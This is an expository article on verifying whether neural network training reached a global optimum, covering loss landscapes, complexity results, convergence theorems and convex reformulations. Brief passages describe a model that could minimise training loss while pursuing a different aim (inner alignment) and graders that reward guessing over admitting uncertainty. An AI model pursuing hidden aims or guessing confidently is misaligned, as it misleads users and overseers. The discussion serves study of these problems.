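# Global and local optima in neural network training: how to verify that training reached the intended solution

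## What it means for training to reach the intended solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The parameters determine which output each input produces, and training is the search for good parameter values. Developers choose a training objective, which is a single number computed from the network's outputs. An algorithm then changes the parameters in small steps to lower that number if it measures error (a loss) or raise it if it measures success (a reward). From time to time, the developers save all the parameters as a checkpoint. People test, release and rely on a particular checkpoint.

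Training normally stops when the objective has nearly stopped improving or the budget runs out. Neither shows whether a better setting of the same parameters exists, or whether the network behaves as its developers wanted. Some safety arguments take convergence as a premise. The argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) rests on four claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, which is roughly the equivalent of an optimum for two competing models. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether theory can be used to detect that a model is at a local minimum.

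### Where descent stops

It helps to picture the loss as a landscape. Every setting of the parameters is a place on the map, and the loss there is the height of the ground. The gradient is the list of slopes at that place, one for each parameter, and it points steeply uphill. Gradient descent computes the gradient, takes a step the opposite way and repeats:

new w = w − α × (gradient at w)

The step size α is the learning rate. In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training examples, so each step is somewhat noisy.

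Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, define a global minimiser of a function as a point where the value is no higher than at any other point. A local minimiser only has to meet this condition within some small distance. For a reward, which is maximised, the definitions are reversed, and "optimum" covers both minima and maxima. If the function is smooth, the gradient at either kind of minimiser must be zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would lower the value. However, a point with zero gradient, called a stationary point, can also be a local maximum. If the function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, a zero gradient does guarantee a global minimum. The loss of a neural network is generally not a convex function of its parameters.

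Even a loss with one parameter, such as f(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w, can have a local minimum that is not the global minimum. The squared term alone has two equally low minima, at w = 1 and w = −1, and adding 0.3w makes the left one lower. The right minimum is then near w = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.29, and the left minimum is near w = −1.04, where the loss is about −0.31. Between them, the loss rises to about 1.01.

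If gradient descent starts at w = 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.05, the slope is 7.8, so the first step leads to 1.5 − 0.05 × 7.8 = 1.11. The next steps lead to about 1.04 and 1.01, and w eventually settles at 0.96. The slope there is zero and every nearby value of w gives a higher loss. Further steps change nothing and the training curve is flat, even though the loss at the bottom of the left valley is 0.60 lower. Measurements at 0.96 can't reveal this, because the left valley could be filled in or made ten times deeper while the loss, slope and curvature at 0.96 stayed exactly the same.

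A loss with two or more parameters can also have saddle points, where it rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. The function x² − y² has one at the origin. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature along the principal directions. As *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) explains, a stationary point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle point if some are positive and others negative. A plateau is a region where the curvature in some directions is close to zero, so the loss is almost flat and descent is slow.

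Training escapes saddles more easily than minima because, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out, noise in the steps can help move the parameters onto the downhill side. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) treated which of the two causes more trouble in practice as an open question. Saddles and minima can also lie in the same flat region. Copying a neuron and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies, in any proportion, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a single stationary point of a small network becomes a flat set of stationary points in a larger one. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) sorts these sets into those with only local minima, those with only saddles, and those with both, where a way down exists from some points but not from others.

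### What a flat training curve leaves open

When the loss stops falling, there are three separate questions to ask. Is the checkpoint globally optimal for its objective? Is the global optimum the intended solution, meaning the behaviour or algorithm that the developers wanted on all inputs that matter? If the checkpoint is only nearly optimal, how far can its behaviour be from that of the optimum? Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though the word "converged" makes them easy to confuse.

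A flat loss curve need not mean that training has found an optimum, or even a stationary point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on the ImageNet photo collection and tracked both the loss and the size of the gradient over the training set. While the learning rate stayed constant, the loss levelled off but the gradient stayed roughly the same size. One run, extended to 300 passes through the data, made no clear progress after about the fiftieth, and the gradient still had not shrunk. A Transformer-XL language model behaved the same way, although on the smaller CIFAR-10 image set the gradient did go to zero.

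The parameters can keep moving during training while the average loss along their path holds steady. For example, on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, gradient descent settles at a point with a learning rate of 0.01 but keeps jumping among a few points with a learning rate of 0.04.

A high learning rate can also keep the loss high by itself. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) studied language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters under a schedule that keeps the rate constant for most of the run and then cuts it quickly. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and drops sharply once the rate is cut. They conjecture that the loss landscape resembles a river at the bottom of a steep valley. In this picture, large steps make the parameters bounce between the valley walls, which keeps the loss high, even as they move downstream. Smaller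 steps then let them settle toward the river.

Lowering the learning rate is a sensible first check on a flat loss curve, but sometimes it makes little difference. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) reports a small network, trained on 8,000 examples, that stalled at a loss of about 0.082. When training restarted from that point with a decaying learning rate, the loss settled just above 0.0815. The paper concludes that the network had converged to a spurious stationary point, a real counterpart of w = 0.96. However, the noise in the data amounted to a loss of 0.09, so the stuck network already fitted the data about as well as the function that generated them would have.

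A model can also make progress while its loss is on a plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to read sixteen numbers and output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss stayed high for a while, then fell abruptly to its optimum. During the plateau, the model already got the easy first output right but gave mostly repetitive outputs for the rest. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely moved, yet the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier position, shifted steadily towards the positions that mattered. Stopping at step 100 because the loss curve was flat would have left the model with only a partial solution. Gopalani and Hu could detect the progress because they knew the correct attention pattern, which nobody knows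 for a large language model.

The size of the gradient is also an unreliable measure of how close training is to a minimum. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, shows a 120-million-parameter language model whose gradient more than doubles late in the run. The cause is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. In layers followed by normalisation, weight decay pulls the ratio of gradient size to parameter size towards √(2λ/γ), where λ is the strength of the decay and γ the learning rate. The ratio therefore rises as the schedule reduces γ towards zero, whatever the distance to a minimum. Defazio's correction removed most of the rise and also gave a notably lower loss with the same architecture and data, which suggests that the ordinary run had not reached the lowest loss the network could achieve.

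### Whether the best score is the wanted behaviour

Suppose training did find the global optimum. It would be the optimum of the loss on the training sample, and that is one of two losses in play. Hardt and Recht write R_S for the average loss on the sample S and R for the expected loss over the whole distribution from which the sample came. They connect the two with an identity:

R = R_S + (R − R_S)

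Training can compute and lower R_S, the average loss on the training sample. The generalisation gap, R − R_S, is the amount by which R_S understates the expected loss R. Intended behaviour is distinct from both, because even R depends on a chosen loss function and an assumed data distribution.

The intended solution may not minimize the training loss, even when nobody has made a mistake. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) considers a small network that can represent the true function exactly, trained on that function's values plus random noise. When the network equals the true function, its remaining errors are exactly the noise. The gradient of the training loss is then a sum of terms weighted by that noise. This sum is almost surely not zero, so the true function is almost surely not a stationary point of the training loss and therefore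 not a minimum. In a simulation with two neurons, 100 data points and two million steps, the parameters crossed a plateau, stayed near the true function for a while, and then moved to a solution that fitted the noise. The effect fades as the noise shrinks and the sample grows, so it is mainly a reason to be careful about the last small improvements in training loss.

Missing data are a larger problem than noisy data. Infinitely many functions can match a training set and diverge elsewhere, as UK AISI notes, so many models may share the global optimum but behave differently on new inputs. Because these models score equally on the objective, the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the data determine which one training produces.

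The objective can also reward the wrong behavior. Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, and admitting ignorance scores zero, so the optimal strategy is never to abstain (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential leaderboards and found only one evaluation, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. If such a grader supplies the training reward, a model at the global optimum never abstains, which is not the solution intended by a developer who wants honest uncertainty.

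Training directly on a loss that encodes the goal can also give worse results on that goal than training on a different loss. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using a loss that weighted pneumonia cases 99 to 1. They also trained networks on the ordinary unweighted loss and adjusted the predictions afterwards. These networks did better on the weighted loss in every run and at every stage of training. Their explanation is that the heavy weighting inflates all predictions of pneumonia, so a network gains less from learning to tell cases apart. The results come from test images, so they do not show whether the networks trained on the weighted loss failed to minimise it on the training data or failed to generalise.

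AI safety researchers use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for part of this. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses "outer alignment" for closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. To test for it, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the objective. "Inner alignment" concerns whether training yields a model with that aim at all. It differs from global optimality because a model could have the lowest possible training loss and still pursue some other aim that happens to coincide with the objective on the training inputs.

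### When the optimum is only nearly reached

Real checkpoints are at best near-optimal. The difference between a checkpoint's objective value and the best value the same network could have is its optimality gap. A small gap does not guarantee that the weights are close to the best setting. In the example above, any w whose loss is within 0.01 of the minimum lies within about 0.05 of the best setting. But if the tilt is reduced from 0.3w to 0.003w, a model at the bottom of the wrong valley has an optimality gap of only 0.006, even though it is still a distance of 2 from the best setting.

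Because the loss is an average, a network with a small gap can also have all its errors on one kind of input. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers and the best possible network makes no errors. A checkpoint with a gap of 0.001 gets one input in a thousand wrong, and those inputs could all be of the kind the developers cared about most. Any useful bound on behaviour therefore requires more information about the shape of the loss or how errors can be distributed across inputs.

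### One better model against every possible model

To show that w = 0.96 is not the global optimum, it is enough to produce w = −1. Put it into the formula, and the loss is −0.3, which is below 0.29. It does not matter how anyone came by the number. A better model of this sort is a witness, and it also measures the failure. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, write J(θ) for the checkpoint's loss, J* for the lowest loss the same class of networks allows and B for the loss of the rival. Since J* cannot exceed B,

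J(θ) − J* ≥ J(θ) − B

Here the witness shows that the gap is at least 0.59, and the true gap is 0.60. The rival must belong to the same class and be evaluated on the same objective and the same data. The objective includes any regularisation, a term that penalises some property of the parameters, such as their size.

A witness proves that a better setting exists, but failing to find one does not prove optimality, which is a claim about every possible setting. A searcher who tries w = 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2 and finds nothing better than 0.96 has learned only about those four points. Yeganegi and colleagues say the same of their own tests. Passing a finite set of challenges shows only that a checkpoint passes that set, and any conclusion about the global optimum needs a separate argument that the challenges cover what matters.

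Establishing optimality requires a certificate, a checkable proof that the gap is zero or below a stated size. For f, the proof is short. The slope, 4w³ − 4w + 0.3, is a cubic, so it is zero at no more than three points. The loss grows without limit in both directions, so its lowest value must occur at one of those points, and comparing the loss at each completes the proof. But nobody can list the stationary points of the loss for a network with billions of parameters, and hardness theorems suggest that no efficient procedure could certify every network.

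A known lower bound on the loss can sometimes show that a checkpoint is globally optimal without a search. Squared error cannot be negative, so a checkpoint that fits every training example exactly is globally optimal. This method usually fails with regularisation, because the lowest possible sum of error and penalty is unknown. For a language model, the lowest possible loss is unknown even without a penalty, because text is partly unpredictable and the best attainable loss is somewhere above zero. A checkpoint's loss alone therefore does not show how far other parameters could lower it.

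## Theorems on local minima and on the difficulty of detecting them

A certificate of optimality must show that no other setting of the parameters gives a lower loss. For the one-parameter loss f, that took a few lines of algebra. Two bodies of theory help determine whether something similar is possible for a real network. Complexity theory measures how much computation it takes to find or recognise an optimum. Other theorems describe the loss landscape and identify networks in which descent cannot get stuck and networks in which it probably will.

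### The cost of finding the best setting

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, whether or not it belongs to NP.

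In 1988, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that training is NP-complete even for a tiny network. Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes that receive all the inputs, and an output node that receives the outputs of the two hidden nodes. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds classifies every example in a given list correctly.

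The proof encodes another NP-complete problem, set splitting, as training data. The set splitting problem is to decide whether a collection of items can be divided into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. Each item becomes a negative example and each listed subset a positive one, with a few extra examples to rule out unintended solutions. If a network classifies every example correctly, each hidden node cuts off some of the negative examples from the rest, and the corresponding items form one of the two groups. If a whole subset fell within one group, the same node would also cut off that subset's positive example, and the network would misclassify it. An algorithm that always found perfect weights when they exist would therefore also solve set splitting.

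The result also limits when a short proof of optimality can exist. Weights that classify every training example correctly prove that the network can fit the training set, but proving that it can't requires an argument that no weights work. Most computer scientists believe that NP differs from co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof. If they are right, there are training sets on which every network of this kind makes errors but no short proof of that fact exists, and therefore no short proof that the best network is optimal.

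Exact training of networks with continuous outputs is probably harder still. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved that it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This problem defines the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, which contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. Their proof uses networks whose hidden neurons output only a weighted sum of their inputs, with connections chosen to make training difficult.

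Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, removed both peculiarities. Their network has two inputs, two outputs and one fully connected hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Deciding whether such a network can fit the data exactly is ∃ℝ-complete, even if the data contain only 13 different labels. For some data sets of whole numbers, every global optimum has irrational weights, which no computer can store exactly as ordinary decimals.

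Small changes to the problem alter its difficulty. With one output instead of two, it drops to NP-complete. If there are more hidden neurons than examples, an exact fit always exists unless two examples have the same input but different labels. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that with activation functions that involve exponentials, such as the sigmoid, the problem may even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could answer every case.

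All these results concern the worst case. They show that any fast algorithm must fail on some specially constructed training sets, but they don't show that photographs or text produce similar ones. Using a different network may also remove the difficulty. Blum and Rivest give the example of a three-node network that is hard to train, although a single node could classify the same data if it also received the products of all pairs of inputs. Standard methods find that node's weights quickly.

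Abrahamsen and colleagues add that they do not know whether training to within a small error ε of the optimum is also hard, and that practical training uses numbers of 32 bits or fewer, whereas their theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Bertschinger and colleagues point to another ∃ℝ-complete problem, placing guards in an art gallery, which custom heuristics solve well in practice. A certificate for one checkpoint therefore remains possible, but the theorems make it implausible that an efficient procedure could supply one for every network and data set.

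### Recognising a local minimum

A more modest aim is to show that training has stopped at a local minimum. The usual tests use the gradient and the eigenvalues of the Hessian, but they are inconclusive when the gradient and the smallest eigenvalue are both zero.

Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, showed how much difficulty this gap can hide. One of their constructions is a polynomial in which every term is a product of two squared variables, such as

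h(u₁, u₂) = u₁⁴ − 4u₁²u₂² + u₂⁴

At the origin, the gradient and the Hessian are zero. The function rises along both axes, but if u₁ and u₂ both equal t, its value is −2t⁴, so the origin is not a local minimum. A direction in which the function decreases is easy to find with two variables, but with n variables it may require a particular combination of them, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with n. Murty and Kabadi proved that deciding whether the origin is a local minimum of such a function is NP-hard.

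The difficulty of detecting local minima depends on the polynomial's degree. A fast test exists for cubic polynomials, according to *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020), but from degree four upwards it is NP-hard even to decide whether a polynomial has a local minimum. Constraints make the problem hard even for quadratic functions. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a function has a local minimum within a region bounded by flat faces.

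The loss of a ReLU network also has creases where the gradient does not exist, because a ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its weighted sum is zero. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) shows that even checking that the loss has no downhill slope in any direction is co-NP-hard for a shallow image network with ReLU neurons and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of a group of values). In a network without kinks, the same check only requires computing the gradient.

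For simpler ReLU networks, an efficient test exists. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks*, treat networks with one hidden layer. The difficulty comes from examples that lie exactly on a neuron's kink. If there are M of these, as many as 2^M smooth pieces of the loss surface can meet at the checkpoint. The algorithm has three steps:

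1. It checks whether some blend of the slopes of the surrounding pieces is zero. If not, there is a direction that lowers the loss.
2. It checks the slope in every direction. Each piece is a cone, and any direction inside it is a mixture of the cone's edges, so the edges are all that need checking. The cones share edges, which leaves only 2M checks.
3. Where the slope is zero, it checks the curvature.

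The procedure finds a direction that lowers the loss, proves that the point is a local minimum, or determines that slope and curvature are not enough to decide. The time the third step takes can grow exponentially, but only with the number of kink examples that have a flat edge. Yun and colleagues estimated this number in 280 training runs on random data. Their largest networks, with 1,000 inputs and ten hidden neurons, ended training with an average of over 1,000 examples close to a kink. The number with a flat edge never exceeded three.

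However, the test applies only exactly at a kink, and training stops near kinks without landing on them. The function |x|, for example, has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so the slope at a nearby point doesn't show that the minimum is close. Tian and So move the parameters to a nearby point that lies exactly on the suspected kinks and test that point. Under a condition on the data, this recognises any checkpoint close enough to a stationary point. Their method also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and neither test can determine whether a local minimum, such as w = 0.96 in the one-parameter example, is global.

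### Networks in which every local minimum is global

A local test is enough for networks that have no bad local minima. Some linear networks, in which every neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged, have this property. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Vidal, Bruna and colleagues, 2017) describes an early theorem that in linear networks with one hidden layer and squared error, every stationary point other than the global minimum is a saddle. In 2016, Kenji Kawaguchi showed that linear networks of any depth also have no bad local minima.

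A linear network with three weights in series, trained to reproduce its input, has the loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². If all three weights are zero, the loss is 1, and both the gradient and the Hessian are zero. Raising all the weights together still lowers the loss, so this point is a saddle, but it is so flat that gradient descent can spend a long time near it. Yun and colleagues mention simple tests of global optimality for deep linear networks, but a linear network of any depth can compute only a linear function of its input.

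Vidal and colleagues report a related result for some networks with ReLU neurons. If the network is large enough and the regularisation scales with the weights in the same way as the output does, a local minimum at which certain weights are zero is also a global minimum. The zero weights leave room for one more neuron. Choosing how much of each possible neuron to include is a convex problem, so if adding a small amount of any neuron there doesn't improve the objective, no other change will. Convex reformulations that can prove optimality for some small networks use the same idea.

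### Why very wide networks reach zero training loss

Another group of theorems follows the path of training instead of classifying every stationary point. Suppose there are n training examples, and let r be the list of the network's errors on them. Changing the parameters to correct one example also changes the output on the others. An n-by-n matrix H records how strongly:

H_ij = (gradient of the output on example i) · (gradient of the output on example j)

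If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the steps are very small, the errors change at the rate

dr/dt = −H r

If the smallest eigenvalue of H never falls below some positive number λ, the sum of squared errors shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2λt). Training therefore can't stall at a positive loss, even though the loss is not convex in the parameters.

H changes little during training because the network is wide. In these proofs, the contribution of each of the m hidden neurons to the output is scaled by 1/√m. Training spreads the correction of errors across many neurons, so each one moves only a short distance, which shrinks as m grows. As a result, few neurons cross the kink in their activation function on any example, and H stays close to its random starting value. Within this small region, the network is almost linear in its parameters, and the loss is almost convex.

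The width that the proofs require can be enormous. In 2018, Simon Du and colleagues proved convergence for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, provided that no two inputs are parallel and that the width is of the order of

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³)

Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H for an infinitely wide network, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, though later proofs need far fewer neurons. Bertschinger and colleagues observed that a little over 1,000 hidden neurons are enough for an exact fit to exist. The rest of the width is there to guarantee that descent will find one. The theorem covers only the training loss, not behaviour on new inputs.

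### Bad local minima in ReLU networks

ReLU networks of ordinary width have bad local minima, and three data points are enough to produce one. For example, two ReLU neurons can exactly fit the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the network has a bad local minimum where both neurons have weight 0, bias 1 and output weight 1/3. At that point, its output is 2/3 for every input, and the sum of squared errors is 2/3.

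Both neurons are well inside their active range on all three inputs, so after any small change of the parameters the network still computes a straight line on the data. The best straight-line fit to these points is the constant 2/3. No small change reduces the loss, so the network is at a local minimum even though another setting of the parameters has zero loss. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2019), a companion paper by Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, uses this idea to construct infinitely many such minima for almost any realistic data set that a linear function cannot fit.

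Their construction shows that bad minima exist, but training might rarely reach them. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies a case in which it does. Safran and Shamir generated targets with a network that sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons, then trained a second network of the same form to match it on normally distributed inputs, so zero loss was achievable. They gave a computer-assisted proof that the loss still has bad local minima for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, training often ended in one, and did so more often as the networks grew. Giving the trained network slightly more neurons than the one that generated the targets made such minima far rarer.

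### Neurons that are inactive on all the data

*Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) proves that under certain conditions training almost always misses the global minimum. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained to minimize the expected squared error. It covers both plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter.

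The argument rests on neurons that never become active. In the three-point example, write the network as

v₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c

and suppose that the second neuron happens to start with w₂ = 0.5 and b₂ = −1. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1 its weighted sums are −1.5, −1 and −0.5. All are negative, so the neuron outputs zero every time.

The slope of the loss is zero with respect to all three of the neuron's parameters. For v₂, the slope is a sum of errors, each multiplied by the neuron's output, which is zero. For w₂ and b₂, the slopes are zero because a small change to either parameter leaves the weighted sums negative and the output at zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves all three parameters unchanged. Adam does too, since its running averages of past gradients also stay at zero. The inputs never change either, so the neuron stays inactive at every later step.

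That leaves a network with one neuron. Its output can only rise or only fall as x increases, and the best such fit to the targets 1, 0 and 1 has a loss of 1/2. Further training therefore cannot bring the loss below 1/2, although the full network could reach zero.

To turn this into a theorem, Jentzen and Riekert need two more facts. The first is that a network with an inactive neuron cannot have a loss arbitrarily close to the minimum. They prove this under the assumption that no network of the given width can represent the target function exactly, as when the target is a smooth curve and the network can only produce piecewise linear functions. The second is that at least one neuron is almost certain to start out inactive if the network is wide enough. Each neuron has some fixed probability q of starting out inactive on all possible inputs, so the probability that none of the m neurons does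 is (1 − q)^m, which tends to zero as m grows.

How quickly the probability of having no inactive neuron tends to zero as a layer widens depends on the number of inputs. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, a neuron is certainly inactive when all its weights and its bias are negative. With d inputs and a symmetric random start, this happens with probability 1/2^(d+1). For two inputs the probability is 1/8, so a layer of 20 neurons has at least a 93% chance of containing an inactive one. For a small image of 784 pixels it is 1/2^785, and no network that anyone could build would be wide enough to make such a neuron likely. This count is crude because it covers only one way of being inactive, and a neuron can more easily be inactive on a finite training set than on the whole range of possible inputs. Even so, the limit of infinite width can be very far from any practical network.

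Jentzen and Riekert use inactive neurons to show that wide networks have local minima at many different levels of loss. Adding an inactive neuron to a narrow network at a local minimum gives a wider network that computes the same function and is also at a local minimum.

Two sequels extend the result to deeper networks. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, proved it for the training loss of deep ReLU networks. The probability of missing the global minimum approaches one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer widens or the number of layers grows. They again assume that the network cannot fit the data exactly, so the data set has to grow with the network.

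Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, drop the assumption about exact fitting. Their result covers fully connected networks of any width and depth, with any non-constant activation function that is flat over some interval, and requires only that the input carries some information about the expected output. But they prove only that the probability of missing the lowest expected loss is greater than zero, which they describe as a rather weak conclusion.

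As narrow ReLU networks get deeper, the probability that random initialization makes their output the same for every input approaches one. Each layer after the first receives only outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative, so a neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all negative stays inactive whatever the earlier layers do. If weights and biases are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, both neurons in a layer of two that follows another layer of two start this way with probability 1/64. The network's output is then constant. With 300 such layers, there is about a 99% chance that at least one has both neurons inactive for this reason.

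### When each set of theorems applies

The convergence and non-convergence theorems both let the width grow and allow random initial parameters, but they reach different conclusions because they differ in whether the network can fit the data exactly. The convergence theorems hold the number of examples fixed and give the network many more neurons than it needs. Some of these neurons may be inactive, but the others can still bring the loss to zero. In the three-point example, a network with four neurons can lose two and still fit the data. Jentzen and Riekert exclude this situation by assumption. In their setting, losing even one neuron always raises the lowest loss the network can reach.

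The 2025 theorem applies to networks that can fit their data, but it does not contradict the convergence theorems. Those theorems allow training to fail with probability up to δ, and the positive probability of missing the optimum in the 2025 theorem can be far smaller than δ.

A network can also miss the global minimum and still have a loss very close to it. Suppose a network approximates the curve x² between 0 and 1 with N straight pieces. The lowest possible mean squared error is 1/(180N⁴), so each additional piece lowers it. With 100 pieces the error is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹, and with 99 it is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹. A network that loses one piece to an inactive neuron has provably missed the global minimum, but the difference is too small to notice. Jentzen and Riekert stress that their theorem still allows training to find local minima whose loss approaches the optimum as the width grows. Researchers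 have proved that this happens in some simplified cases, such as networks with a single input in which only the biases change.

A large language model meets the conditions of neither group of theorems. It cannot reach zero loss, and with trillions of words of training text, a width of n⁶ would be far too large to build. In that respect it is closer to the setting of the non-convergence theorems, but those concern fully connected networks with activation functions that are flat over some interval. Language models use attention, have connections that carry signals past each layer, and often use smooth activation functions that are not flat over any interval, so the proof that an inactive neuron stays inactive does not carry over.

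For a particular checkpoint, looking directly for inactive neurons is more informative. This means running the model on a large sample of its training data and recording which neurons never activate. These neurons are spare capacity, and putting one to use may produce a witness. In the three-point example, giving the inactive neuron a weight of −1 and a bias of 0, and readjusting the other parameters, reduces the loss from 1/2 to zero.

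## Small networks whose global optimality can be proved

For some small networks, one can prove that no change to the parameters would lower the objective. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) showed that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight decay is equivalent to solving a convex problem. Every local minimum of a convex problem is global, so solving it gives the lowest objective value the network can have, and one can compare a trained checkpoint's objective with that value.

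### Rewriting training as a convex problem

The network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(uⱼ · x)

where uⱼ is the list of weights coming into hidden neuron j and αⱼ is its output weight. A bias is simply a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With n training inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, the training objective is

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²)

The second term is weight decay, written as a penalty on the squared weights with strength β. The objective is not convex because αⱼ multiplies uⱼ and the ReLU has a kink, and the reformulation removes both causes.

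Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an example that shows how to remove the multiplication between weights. One neuron has to map the input 1 to the target 1, with the objective (1 − α ReLU(u))² + ½(u² + α²). If both weights are positive, the prediction depends only on their product v = uα. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, and it then equals v. The objective becomes (1 − v)² + v, a parabola whose lowest value is 0.75, at v = 1/2. In larger networks, the penalty for a given vector αu is likewise smallest when ‖u‖ equals |α|. Each neuron's penalty is then β times the length of αu, where β is the regularization strength.

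To deal with the kink, consider which training points a neuron switches on, meaning that its weighted sum there is not negative. While this pattern stays the same, the neuron's outputs on the training data are a linear function of its incoming weights. There are only finitely many patterns. For the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line, a neuron's weighted sum is a straight line wx + b, which crosses zero at most once. It can therefore switch on six sets of points:

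- none of them
- only 1
- 0 and 1
- only −1
- −1 and 0
- all three

No neuron can switch on 0 alone, or −1 and 1 without 0. In general, the number of patterns P satisfies

P ≤ 2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)] ≤ 2r (e(n−1)/r)^r

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and r is the rank of the data (the number of independent dimensions they span). Three points on a line have r = 2 once the constant input for the bias is included, so the first bound gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6.

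The convex problem has two vectors for each pattern k: vₖ for neurons with a positive output weight and wₖ for neurons with a negative one. Let Dₖᵢ be 1 if pattern k switches point i on and 0 if it does not. The problem is to minimise

½ Σᵢ (Σₖ Dₖᵢ (vₖ − wₖ) · xᵢ − yᵢ)² + β Σₖ (‖vₖ‖ + ‖wₖ‖)

subject to the condition that vₖ and wₖ really produce pattern k. Their products with xᵢ must not be negative where the point is on, or positive where it is off.

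This is a linear regression with a group penalty. Because the penalty applies to the length of each whole vector, most vectors are exactly zero at the optimum. Each nonzero v becomes one neuron, with incoming weights v/√‖v‖ and output weight √‖v‖. Each nonzero w becomes a neuron in the same way, but with a negative output weight.

Pilanci and Ergen proved that the two problems have the same lowest value if the network has at least m* neurons, where m* is the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any solution of the convex problem and is at most n + 1. The time needed to solve the convex problem with standard methods grows as d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the data matrix. This is polynomial in the number of examples for a fixed rank but exponential in the rank, as expected from the hardness theorems. For 300 points in general position in ten dimensions,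 there are nearly 10¹⁷ patterns.

### Testing a checkpoint pattern by pattern

Wang and colleagues used the reformulation to test whether a trained network is globally optimal. They proved that at any stationary point, neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight have incoming weights that point in the same direction. Merging these neurons leaves the objective unchanged and gives a point in the convex problem. The test checks whether that point satisfies the convex problem's optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions).

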